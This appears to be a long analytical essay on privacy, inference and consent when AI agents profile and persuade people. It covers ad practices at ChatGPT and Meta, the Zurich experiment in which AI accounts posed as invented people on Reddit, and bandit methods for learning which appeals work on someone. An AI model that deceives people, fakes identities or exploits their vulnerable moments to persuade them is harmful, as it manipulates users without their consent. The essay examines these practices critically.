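The theory gives clearer answers in a clinic than in a conversation with an AI agent. The household agent plans meals, looks up trains and listens to someone's worries about their mother, so it is unclear which setting's norms should apply. Its operator could also argue that drawing conclusions about people has become the norm because people now expect assistants to do it.

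Register and colleagues add that people may come to treat an agent as a confidant, though the experiments they review conflict on whether people then disclose more.

They also distinguish two kinds of access to someone's information. For weak access, a system only has to acquire the information, while strong access requires an observer who perceives or understands it. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI agent could be such an observer. One view requires only that the agent understand what the information means, and another requires that it be conscious. If agents have only weak access, and nobody else can read the conversation, the resident could talk about her drinking without anyone judging her. But weak access is enough to do harm, since an insurer's software could raise her premium without any person learning why.

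An inference may also change how a person sees herself. If the household agent told the resident that she seemed depressed, she might seek help, or she might feel ashamed and watched in her own home.

### Judging the conclusion instead of the data

Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argue that European data-protection law gives people some control over the data that goes into a system but very little over the conclusions that come out. They propose a new right covering "high-risk inferences". Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, an operator would have to explain three things:

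1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. The city would struggle to explain why heating records are an acceptable basis for judging someone's mental health, or why it needs to know about depression to save energy. The earlier inference about residents caring for a sick parent would have trouble meeting the third requirement, because it was wrong about most of the people it picked out. A more accurate model could solve that problem, but it wouldn't make the inference any more acceptable.

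Under this approach, an operator also cannot justify inferences just by saying that everybody expects them nowadays. Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that a practice can become common without becoming justifiable.

How much the right would cover depends on the meaning of "high-risk". The first definition includes any inference that invades privacy or damages reputation, and also any that is hard to verify but used for an important decision. A later version joins these two conditions with "and". Under that narrower wording, a correct inference that a resident is pregnant might not be covered, since it is easy to verify. "Important" decisions are those with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. A persuasive agent mostly makes small decisions, such as which evening to mention a flight, and only the wider definition would clearly cover the inferences behind them.

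The proposal also leaves open when it is acceptable to infer someone's health or politics from a source such as clicking behaviour, and how thoroughly operators should test their methods. According to its summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, standards for both still have to be developed.

### How people react to inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 ChatGPT users in the United States to judge 215 inferences about themselves and report how the inferences made them feel. The users were more curious than distressed. On scales from 1 to 5, they averaged 4.33 for feeling interested, 1.67 for upset and 1.72 for afraid. Their average comfort with the inferences was 3.97.

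Even so, 14 of the 18 people were uncomfortable with at least one inference. People reacted worst to inferences they found both intrusive and surprising. These 23 inferences had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. When an inference surprised people, they tended to ask how the system could have known. One woman did not dispute the inference that she might be socially isolated, but she had not expected anyone to draw it from her earlier conversations. Her reaction fits Rumbold and Wilson's view that people don't knowingly give up information they don't realize others can infer.

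Participants were uncomfortable with 15 inferences even though they thought them right, and with 22 that they thought wrong. Twelve people objected to inferences that fell outside their main use of ChatGPT. One used it for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

Comfort fell sharply when the information left the platform. Participants rated their comfort at 3.75 on average with the AI company using an inference to improve future conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it to choose advertisements, and 2.34 with outside tools using it to act for them. They had chosen to deal with the company, and some explicitly accepted a loss of privacy in return for its help, but they had made no such agreement with advertisers. They were also less comfortable with the platform using inferences about their relationships (3.11) than about their interests (4.17). The household agent's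 inferences about the resident's mother would be among the less welcome.

A sample of 18 can show what sorts of objection people raise, but not how common they are. Even if the researchers had chosen participants at random, 14 out of 18 would be compatible with anything from about half of all users to more than nine in ten. The participants were young, mostly used AI every day and had volunteered to let a research tool read their chats, so they may be unusually relaxed about privacy. The 215 ratings come from the same 18 people, so they don't make up for these limitations.

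The difference between ratings of the platform and ratings of advertisers is better supported, since each participant rated both for the same inferences. But the questions always described the platform as using the inferences to improve conversations and advertisers as using them for targeting, so participants may have objected more to the use than to the company.

### What outgoing messages give away

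An assistant can reveal a sensitive fact to outsiders without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that books a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The assistant never mentions diabetes, but the travel coordinator, a contact from work, can easily guess it from the two requests.

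To measure this, the researchers invented ten people, each with a memory of ordinary facts and activities. They added three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as insomnia, a religion or money trouble. Five current models then answered routine messages about travel, meals and meetings on each person's behalf. The researchers left out tasks that required the sensitive information. Another model read only the reply and guessed the sender's private attributes. The researchers also ran every case without the sensitive records and subtracted the guesses that were still correct.

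The table shows how often at least one of five replies named the attribute outright, and how often the guesser's first answer was right for at least one of the five. The privacy instruction was not to overshare and to include only the personal details the recipient needed.

| Model | Named | Guessed | Named, with privacy instruction | Guessed, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
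| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The instruction is worth having because it reduced both kinds of leak in every model, and the assistants still met the users' practical requirements almost as often. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash would have scored perfectly on a check for forbidden words even though their replies still contained clues to users' private information. Typical clues were a request for blackout curtains, which suggests insomnia, and a need to be back before sundown on Friday, which suggests Judaism.

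Neither more reasoning by the model nor removing the name of the condition from its memory solved the problem. With the privacy instruction in place, removing the name lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's rate only from 21.0 to 20.6 per cent, because a list of diabetic supplies is as informative as the diagnosis.

These rates are higher than the risk from a single message, because one revealing reply among five was enough to count as a leak. The guesser was also told to look for private attributes, unlike a busy hotel clerk. But a colleague who knows the sender and sees many of her messages might guess more than a stranger could from one.

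Huang and colleagues suggest several remedies but did not test them. An assistant could ask whether a room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine, and get the user's approval before sending anything revealing. A separate program could remove clues from the reply, or keep irrelevant sensitive memories from reaching the assistant.

### Hiding the clues

Another approach is to remove the clues before they reach the assistant. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might remember from a query, warns the user if this is sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

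The researchers tested two versions on about 36 queries. One was a model trained on queries from five users, and the other worked from ten examples in its instructions. GPT-4o rated 94.4 per cent of the trained version's rewrites, and all of the other's, as linking the content less closely to the user. Two of the researchers compared ChatGPT's answers and found them as useful as before rewriting for 87 per cent of the trained version's rewrites and 91 per cent of the other's. Predicting a memory took these models well under half a second, so the delay is small.

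The test did not measure whether the rewrites stopped ChatGPT from drawing the inference. A person who asks for ways to quit cannabis is still more likely than most to use it, even if she words the question impersonally. The researchers also tested queries one at a time, whereas an assistant with memory can combine clues from months of conversation. Hiding one clue does little when many others support the same conclusion, which is also why the necessity argument failed.

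Even if the rewriting worked perfectly, it would make some advice worse. A user who hides her diabetes from the assistant will get recipes that aren't adapted to it. The rewriting program also has to read the original query, so she must either run the program herself or trust whoever does.

Monteiro and colleagues would instead give users control over the inferences themselves. A user would see each new inference beside the messages that led to it and could reject it. She could later correct it, restrict it or let it expire, and anyone outside the platform would need her approval to use it for a particular purpose. This would let the resident keep a useful inference about her heating and delete the one about her depression. But an agent may draw dozens of inferences in a week, and the researchers acknowledge that constant requests for permission could become intolerable.

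## What people can consent to

Even permission for every inference would leave out much of what a persuasive agent does. A resident who approves the entry "heating runs for two hours after she leaves" has agreed to let the agent keep that fact, but not to receive messages chosen because they influence her, or to let the agent learn which ones do.

### Four things to agree to

A person might agree to let others collect her data, draw inferences from it, try to influence her, or run experiments on her. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a utility can collect data through a smart meter without trying to persuade anyone, and an advertiser can put a poster in a lift without knowing anything about the people who will see it.

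Consent usually counts as valid only if it meets four conditions. The person must understand what she is agreeing to (informed). She must agree to something in particular, not to whatever the operator thinks of later (specific). She must be able to refuse without serious loss (voluntary) and to change her mind (revocable). European data-protection law sets similar conditions. The table applies the four conditions to the household agent.

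| | Informed | Specific | Voluntary | Revocable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Feasible: the city can list the meter, calendar and chats | Feasible: it can ask about each source | Doubtful if a cheaper tariff depends on it | Mostly: she can disconnect and delete |
| Inference | Hard: nobody knows the conclusions yet | Partly: she can rule out subjects such as health | Doubtful for the same reason | Hard: the agent can draw a deleted conclusion again |
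| Influence | Partly: the city can describe its aims and methods | Feasible: one goal and a list of permitted tactics | Doubtful if the agent tailors the request itself | Only for future messages |
| Experiment | Partly: she can know about the trial but perhaps not which version she gets | Feasible for one trial, hard for constant updating | Feasible if people who refuse keep the ordinary service | Partly: what the agent learned from her may remain |

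Consent to data collection comes closest to meeting all four conditions, which may be why operators ask for it most often. Consent to inference is harder to revoke. If the resident deletes the entry "probably depressed", the agent can infer this again next week from the same meter readings, so she needs to be able to forbid inferences about a subject as well as delete an entry.

An agent can also use its influence to obtain consent. If it has learned that the resident says yes when she is tired, it could ask for access to her email late in the evening. An operator can avoid this by asking everyone for permission in the same words and at a neutral time, without using the profile.

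People can consent most easily to an experiment that has a beginning and an end. The students in the Beijing dormitory trial, for example, joined a study that lasted a few weeks. A household agent that revises its approach after every message is running an experiment with no set end, and its users may never think of themselves as participants.

### Why a notice and an "agree" button fall short

Operators usually seek consent by publishing a notice and asking people to accept it. A notice can't list future inferences, because even a profile of 50 facts contains 19,600 sets of three, and any set might support a new conclusion. A better model may also find next year what today's model misses in the same records. The city could promise to avoid whole subjects, such as health and family. That would help, though a rule about heating times can still pick out depressed residents without mentioning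 depression.

The uses of people's data can also change after they share it. In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* noted that OpenAI was not then interested in putting advertisements into ChatGPT's conversations, but advised readers to be sceptical. OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026. Someone who told ChatGPT about her debts in 2024 had little reason to think about advertisers. Meta was more careful when it started using conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, for advertising. It left out conversations from before the change, according to MacRumors' *Your Meta AI Chats Will Soon Influence the Ads You See* (2025).

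Describing a tactic may also weaken it. Suppose the household agent told the resident that it would bring up her mother on anxious evenings because she is easier to persuade then. The resident would probably discount the remark or resent it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites earlier research in which warning people of a message's persuasive intent made them both harder to persuade and less willing to engage. Disclosure doesn't weaken every tactic, though. The monthly cost of heating an empty house is just as persuasive if the agent says in advance that it will mention it. Whether disclosure is enough to stop a tactic from being manipulative is a separate question.

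Refusing can also leave people worse off. If the city gives a cheaper tariff only to homes that connect the agent, a resident who is short of money can hardly say no. A free assistant that works less well for people who turn down its terms creates a milder form of the same pressure.

Finally, one person's agreement covers data about others. The meter records the partner who works nights and the teenager who showers at two in the morning, but only the resident pressed the button to agree. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* found that Facebook's revised policy covers information that other people give Meta's AI about a user. Asking everyone is fairer but may not be practical. If 80 per cent of people would agree, and four members of a household decided independently, all four would agree in only 41 per cent of homes (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ×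 0.8). A single refusal would deprive the other three of the service. It seems better to restrict what the agent does with shared data. For example, it could be allowed to work out when the house is empty but not who was awake at two.

### Asking an agent to push

The case for consent is strongest when a person wants help resisting something she knows she will want later. A smoker knows that she will want a cigarette on Thursday after work. On Sunday she asks an agent to track her location and spending, predict her cravings, and be blunt with her when one comes. She can also let it try several kinds of message and keep the one that works. In a few sentences, she has agreed to data collection, inference, influence and experimentation, all for a purpose she chose.

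Ulysses did something similar when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. It would be odd to forbid such arrangements in the name of autonomy, since they let people act on goals they have thought about. They can still work when the person understands them. Someone who puts her alarm clock across the room knows why it is there, and still has to get up to turn it off.

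This argument supports only what the person actually asked for, so the request needs some content:

- A goal in her own words. "No cigarettes" is clear, whereas "be healthier" could license remarks about her weight or offers of vitamins.
- Limits on data and tactics. She might allow reminders of what she spends on tobacco but no invented statistics, no messages to her partner and no mention of her father's lung cancer.
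- An end date, after which the agent has to ask again.
- A record of what the agent inferred and tried, which she can read when she isn't craving anything.
- A way out that doesn't depend on persuading the agent.

The difficult part is deciding how she can withdraw her consent. On Thursday evening she writes, "Leave me alone, I'm having one." This may be the craving she asked the agent to help her resist, or she may have decided to put off quitting until after her exams. The plan is nearly useless if any refusal cancels it, but some refusals have to cancel it or she can't leave.

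One answer is for the agent to stop pressing her as soon as she tells it to, but not to assume she has given up the plan. The next morning it asks once, in neutral words, whether she wants to carry on, and it treats silence as a no. She will sometimes give in to a craving this way, but she can try to quit again the next day. The opposite mistake is worse in her case, because it means software pressing a person who has refused, on the assumption that its estimate of her real wishes is more accurate than her own.

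The balance differs where one lapse can be ruinous. Some gambling self-exclusion schemes keep a person out for a fixed period even if she asks to come back. An agent could similarly block her betting payments for, say, six months, provided she chose that exact measure and its length beforehand. Blocking a payment is also easier to specify than "whatever it takes to change my mind".

When she ends the plan, the operator should delete what it learned for it, because a record of when someone's resolve is weakest would be valuable to a tobacco company. The permission also doesn't cover the operator's other aims. A resident who asks the household agent for smaller bills has invited it to talk about heating. The city could argue that her request covers flights too, since they also cost money, so she would do well to name the subjects she wants to keep out.

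Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a personal agent that plans how to reach a goal the user shares, then works toward it on its own, partly by making unprompted suggestions. Users choose which apps it can reach and can disconnect them, tell it to forget things, and read a full record of what it has done and plans to do. It checks with them before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. These approvals cover actions Muse takes on the user's behalf. The announcement mentions no comparable setting for how strongly Muse may try to influence the user.

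### What ChatGPT and Meta AI ask of their users

Most people never write themselves a contract of this kind. They accept an assistant's settings, often as they find them.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, a user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. When memory based on chat history reached free users, BGR reported that it was on by default except in European countries, and that saved memories were on by default outside the EU. OpenAI's current help page explains how to turn memory off but doesn't state the default setting.

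Withdrawing consent can take several steps. A user who wants ChatGPT to forget her mother's illness has to delete the saved memory, the chat where she mentioned it, and any file that refers to it. If the illness appears in her email, she also has to disconnect that account. Choosing "Don't mention this again" reduces later references but doesn't delete the source. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if she turns it on again. She also can't rely on the memory summary to find everything, since OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that may omit details.

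ChatGPT has separate controls for advertising. OpenAI began showing advertisements to adults on the Free and Go plans in the United States on 9 February 2026, and had extended them to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). When personalisation is on, ChatGPT can use past chats and memory to choose advertisements. Advertisers never see the conversations and receive only totals, such as views and clicks. Advertisements do not appear near conversations about health or politics.

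OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that a user who turns off personalisation will still see advertisements matched to her current chat. To remove them, she can pay for a higher plan or stay on the free one with fewer messages a day and without some tools, such as image generation. When she reaches the lower message limit, she may see a banner offering to turn advertisements back on. It's hard to call this coercion, since she can still use the service for free. But the offer appears when she wants to finish something, which is a poor time to consider a privacy choice.

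Meta gives users of Meta AI less room to refuse. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise posts and advertisements in most regions. Someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for boots. The company promised not to base advertisements on conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. People can adjust the advertisements they see, but *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025) found that they could keep their conversations out of the system only if they stopped using Meta AI. *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads* (Hersey and Figueiredo, 2025) reported that the plan initially excluded the UK, the EU and South Korea, and that Meta confirmed users could not opt out. The practice was still in place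 in November 2026, when a Japanese government working group described it in its yearly review of large platforms (日本時事新聞, *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用*, 2026).

Christy Harris, a privacy manager at Meta, told reporters that people had already assumed the company was doing this. If so, few will have felt deceived, but expecting a practice is different from agreeing to it, and they still had no way to refuse. The American campaign group EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Meta's email to users referred only to "interactions with AIs", without making clear that this included chats, and that the company offered no opt-in.

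In June 2026 Meta announced another change, to begin in July in the United States and a number of other countries. According to Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026), people's purchases and games on other companies' sites, which already shaped the advertisements they saw, would also shape their feeds and the AI's answers. People could still stop Meta from using this information for personalisation, but they would lose some control over the profile behind it, because Meta would remove the setting that let them disconnect the information from their accounts. Turning personalisation off doesn't stop the collection, as Gangwar (2026) points out in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*.

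Muse has stricter terms. Meta keeps Muse conversations out of its advertising systems, but by default the company can train its models on them, Fried (2026) notes in *Meta's new motto*. Users can turn this off, but they may find it harder to withdraw conversations already used for training, since outsiders know little about what companies remove. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News in *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that there is "very little transparency" about the process.

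Where someone lives also affects what they can refuse. People in the EU and UK can object to some uses of their data under Meta's new AI terms, as Cole (2026) explains in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*. OpenAI did not at first offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

Neither of the two companies describes a control that lets users choose separately whether to take part in experiments. OpenAI publicly called its advertising a test, and in March 2026 it cited low dismissal rates as an encouraging result. Users supply data for that test whether they close an advertisement or leave it open.

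### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on people who posted on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members. Posters share an opinion and invite others to change their minds by arguing against it. They award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers had language models write replies and posted them from accounts that looked like those of ordinary members. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports 13 accounts, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments. The researchers measured success in deltas. For the personalised replies, another model first guessed traits such as gender, age and political leaning from the poster's Reddit history. The model writing the reply could then fit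 its argument to that person.

In some replies, the accounts posed as people with invented backgrounds, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers checked each comment for harm before it was posted, but they told neither the posters nor the moderators that AI had written it. According to iAfrica, the instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given consent. This could have made a model less likely to refuse to profile strangers without their permission.

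In the draft results, the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and users never raised concerns that AI might be involved. Because users didn't know they were in a study, none of them withdrew.

The researchers told the moderators about the study afterwards, and the moderators told the forum in late April 2025. The moderators called the study "psychological manipulation", as Engadget reported in *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, and complained to the university. Its ethics commission replied that it had investigated and given the lead researcher a formal warning. The commission thought suppressing publication would be disproportionate because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important, and it had no power to block publication anyway.

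That position lasted a few days. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company prepared formal legal demands. The university then told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating. Its ethics committee had described the study as "exceptionally challenging", but its advice was not binding. A spokesperson told Ho (2025) that future reviews would be stricter.

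The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments but defended the study. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they said that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The study's abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), refers to warnings that malicious actors could use such systems to manipulate public opinion, and the researchers argued that platforms needed evidence to defend themselves. They also called the setting ethical because people there ask for arguments against their views.

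The best part of the defence is that posters on r/changemyview had consented to influence, more clearly than almost anyone else online. But they expected it from other people, under rules that barred AI comments, and a survivor's testimony is persuasive because the writer lived through it. They had not agreed to let a model search their old posts for clues about their politics, or to take part in an experiment.

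The researchers had alternatives, which weakens the argument from necessity. They could have recruited people and told them that some replies would come from AI, without revealing which. Participants would have been more suspicious than usual, making the results less realistic, but the study would still have been possible. The researchers could also have approached the moderators, who said they gladly help researchers who ask first. The moderators' permission could not have replaced the posters' own, but the moderators might have refused to allow the invented identities.

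In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that taking part in research is a service, so participants have to know about the risks even when these are minimal. The harm also went beyond the people who received the replies. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Checking each comment for harmful content would not have caught this harm, because a polite, well-argued comment from a person who does not exist does the same damage.

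### Whether people accept AI outreach

In February and March 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom what they thought of being contacted by a persuasive AI. Each person named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read a short description of a campaign that took a different position on it. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or to persuade, and whether a human campaigner or an AI chatbot would do the talking. Participants gave their views without talking to a campaigner or a chatbot.

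The table gives the average change on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks differences too small to distinguish from chance.

| Rating | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18* / −0.23 | +0.02* / −0.03* |
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
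| Positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |

People felt threatened mainly by the attempt to persuade them. Their objection to AI was more about whether a machine should be doing this at all. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, AI raised agreement with the statement "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate" more than persuasive intent did. Persuasion did not provoke a stronger reaction when it came from AI, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected it to. In the UK, the two objections partly overlapped on four of the six ratings.

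People were hardly less willing to take part when the campaigner was an AI, even though they rated its use more than half a point less acceptable. The estimates rule out a drop in willingness of much more than a fifth of a point. People may therefore talk to a system that they think nobody should be using, so an operator can't treat a high sign-up rate as proof of approval. Some people may even prefer talking to an AI. In the UK, those who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk to it.

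Respondents were reacting to a description they had read for about twenty seconds, and the campaign it described was always on the other side of an issue they cared about. The study therefore has little bearing on a smoker who chooses an agent to help her quit. It does suggest that political operators have a reason to hide their use of AI. Respondents thought worse of an organisation when they knew it was using AI, and a campaign that keeps its chatbot secret avoids that reaction as long as nobody finds out.

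## How a profile becomes a message, and how much it adds

A campaign that keeps its chatbot secret still has to decide what the chatbot should say to each voter. If it has a profile of a voter, it can use it in two ways. The chatbot can try different appeals on her and record which ones work, or a language model can read the profile and write a message to suit her. Both reduce her privacy. The campaign gains whatever extra influence the tailored message has over the best message it could have sent to everyone. Experiments have produced different estimates of that gain.

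### Learning by trial which appeal works

*Selecting Effective Means to Any End* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2010) discusses the persuasion profile, a record of how strongly each influence strategy is likely to affect one person. The strategies might include quoting an expert, mentioning what the neighbours do, or saying that an offer ends soon. Unlike a list of someone's tastes, the profile is useful whatever the operator wants. If the resident tends to follow her neighbours, knowing this helps the operator sell her a heat pump or a holiday, or persuade her to vote for a candidate.

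An operator can fill in the profile by giving people a questionnaire or by watching what they do. In *Personalizing persuasive technologies*, Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues call these explicit and implicit personalisation. *Adaptive persuasive systems* (2012) used a questionnaire. Its 73 participants received text messages meant to reduce snacking, and those whose messages matched their scores cut down more than those who got random or deliberately mismatched ones. In *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, Kaptein had an online shop build profiles as customers used it, and the shop earned more than a version that did not adapt. In *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, Kaptein and van Halteren (2012) used the same approach for email reminders in a field trial with 1,129 people.

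Kaptein and Kruijswijk (2016), in *StreamingBandit*, point out that many such systems solve what statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide her coins between trying each one and playing the best so far. For a persuasive agent, each appeal is a machine and each message is a coin. A simple version of the household agent could work like this:

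1. For each appeal, the agent keeps two counts: messages the resident acted on and messages she ignored. It starts with numbers based on other residents, say 3 and 7 for an appeal to cost, and 2 and 8 for an appeal to what the neighbours do. Its estimates are therefore 30 and 20 per cent.
2. The agent draws a random guess at the true rate of each appeal. The guesses cluster around the estimates, and they spread more widely when the counts are small. It sends the appeal with the higher guess, so it usually talks about cost but sometimes tries the neighbours.
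3. It sends the message about cost, and she turns the heating down. The counts for cost become 4 and 7, and the estimate rises from 30 per cent to 4/11, or about 36 per cent. If she had ignored the message, the estimate would have fallen to 3/11, or 27 per cent. The estimate for the neighbours stays at 20 per cent.
4. The agent repeats the process with the new counts.

A contextual bandit also takes the situation into account. It might keep separate estimates for ordinary evenings and for evenings before a flight. An agent could learn this way to mention the resident's mother when the resident is anxious, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

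### Giving the profile to a language model

A language model can tailor its first message to the resident from a description of her, without needing a history of trials. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* tested this in seven small studies covering marketing, politics and health. ChatGPT wrote messages to match traits such as personality or political orientation, and these messages shifted people's attitudes and stated intentions.

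A model can also learn about a person during the conversation. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) describes a dialogue in which a person mentioned working as a "lab tech". The model inferred that the person thought scientifically, and changed their view by separating metaphor from reality. When another person objected that protests block traffic and bother friends, the model stopped arguing from abstract principles and explained what protests achieve in practice.

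It is hard to decide which parts of a user's long history matter. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem using data from r/changemyview, the forum where the Zurich researchers ran their experiment. Each post in the data came with an average of 784 earlier posts and comments by the same user. For a post about healthcare, the system might generate a query about whether the user values individual autonomy above collective benefit. It then finds the user's past writing that is relevant to the query and summarises it as a profile. A second model uses the profile to predict whether a given reply will change the user's mind.

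Adding profiles raised the largest open model's F1 score from 33 to 47 per cent. This score combines the share of successful replies the model found with the share of its positive predictions that were right. The model's ability to rank replies hardly improved. Given one reply that had changed a mind and one that had not, it would rank the successful one higher about 68 per cent of the time with the profile and 65 per cent without it. GPT-4o mini ranked replies slightly worse with the profile. The system only predicts how people react to replies that others wrote, but a persuader who can't predict what will work on someone has little basis for tailoring a message to them.

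An operator can also combine the two methods. *MERIT* (2026) describes a language-model persuader designed for conversations with the same person over several years. It keeps separate memories of past sessions, the person's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies succeeded, and how the person negotiates. The language model uses all four to write its next reply, so the record of trials guides the writing.

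### Measuring the gain

The personalisation gain is the extra influence an agent gets from knowing the individual. Let p(message, person) be the chance that a person responds to a message, and let E stand for the average over everyone. The gain is then:

E[max over messages of p(message, person)] − max over messages of E[p(message, person)]

The first term is the average result when the operator picks the best message for each person. The second is the average result when it picks the one message that works best on average across everyone.

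Suppose a city has two equally common types of resident. One type responds to a message about cost 30 per cent of the time and to a message about the neighbours 10 per cent of the time. The other type does the reverse. If the operator sends everyone the same message, 20 per cent respond. If the operator has a perfect profile and sends each resident the better message, 30 per cent respond, a gain of 10 points. If the profile identifies the right type only 80 per cent of the time, the response rate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 per cent, a gain of 6 points. If the two rates are 21 and 19 per cent instead of 30 and 10, even a perfect profile adds only 1 point.

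| Residents | Profile | Best single message | Tailored | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal types, 30% and 10% | Always right | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Two equal types, 30% and 10% | Right 80% of the time | 20% | 26% | 6 points |
| Two equal types, 21% and 19% | Always right | 20% | 21% | 1 point |
| Nine in ten of one type, 30% and 10% | Always right | 28% | 30% | 2 points |
| Nine in ten of one type, 30% and 10% | Right 80% of the time | 28% | 26% | −2 points |

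The last row shows that tailoring can backfire. When most people are alike, one message already suits nearly everyone, and the operator would do better to ignore even a fairly good profile, because using it sends the wrong message to some of the majority. When this profile puts someone in the minority type, it is right only 31 per cent of the time, for the same reason that most residents who looked like carers were not carers.

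Small differences between people also make a profile harder to learn. Suppose the agent tries each of two appeals five times on someone, then uses whichever did better, choosing at random if they tie. If the appeals have success rates of 30 and 10 per cent, the agent picks the right one about 78 per cent of the time. With rates of 21 and 19 per cent, that falls to 53 per cent, and the agent gains less than a tenth of a percentage point.

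An operator may still want a gain of 1 percentage point, because in a city of a million people it means 10,000 more act on the message. But all million people have given up some privacy to produce that gain.

The formula also means that experiments have to compare matched messages with the best single message for everyone. The snacking study compared them with random and mismatched messages, both of which are probably worse than a single good message, so its result overstates the gain.

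### Tailored messages against untailored ones

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued online for about ten minutes, for or against at random, with either GPT-4 or another participant. In some debates the opponent saw the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts "astutely". People who debated this informed GPT-4 had 81.2 per cent higher odds of ending closer to their opponent's view than people who debated an uninformed human, a figure often quoted to show the power of tailoring.

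That comparison changes both the debater and the data. GPT-4 without the six facts already had odds 21.9 per cent higher than the human's, though this difference could have been due to chance. Adding the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about 48.7 per cent (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487). The original paper reported this gain as statistically significant, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected range runs from a loss of 2.9 per cent to a gain of 127.6 per cent, so the study can't establish that tailoring helped. Only 150 people had debated each version of GPT-4.

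The mistaken reading has spread anyway. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2 per cent figure as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, and refers to a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments on appeals for cancer charities. Participants read six short social media posts and could donate part of a real ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts addressed everyone, while others addressed one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw posts meant for their own group and posts meant for a very different one.

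In the first experiment, with 658 people, the tailored posts did not raise significantly more money than the generic ones. In the second, with 642, the tailored posts raised 13.7 per cent of the bonus and the generic ones 11.1 per cent, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts but had new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. Participants rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7).

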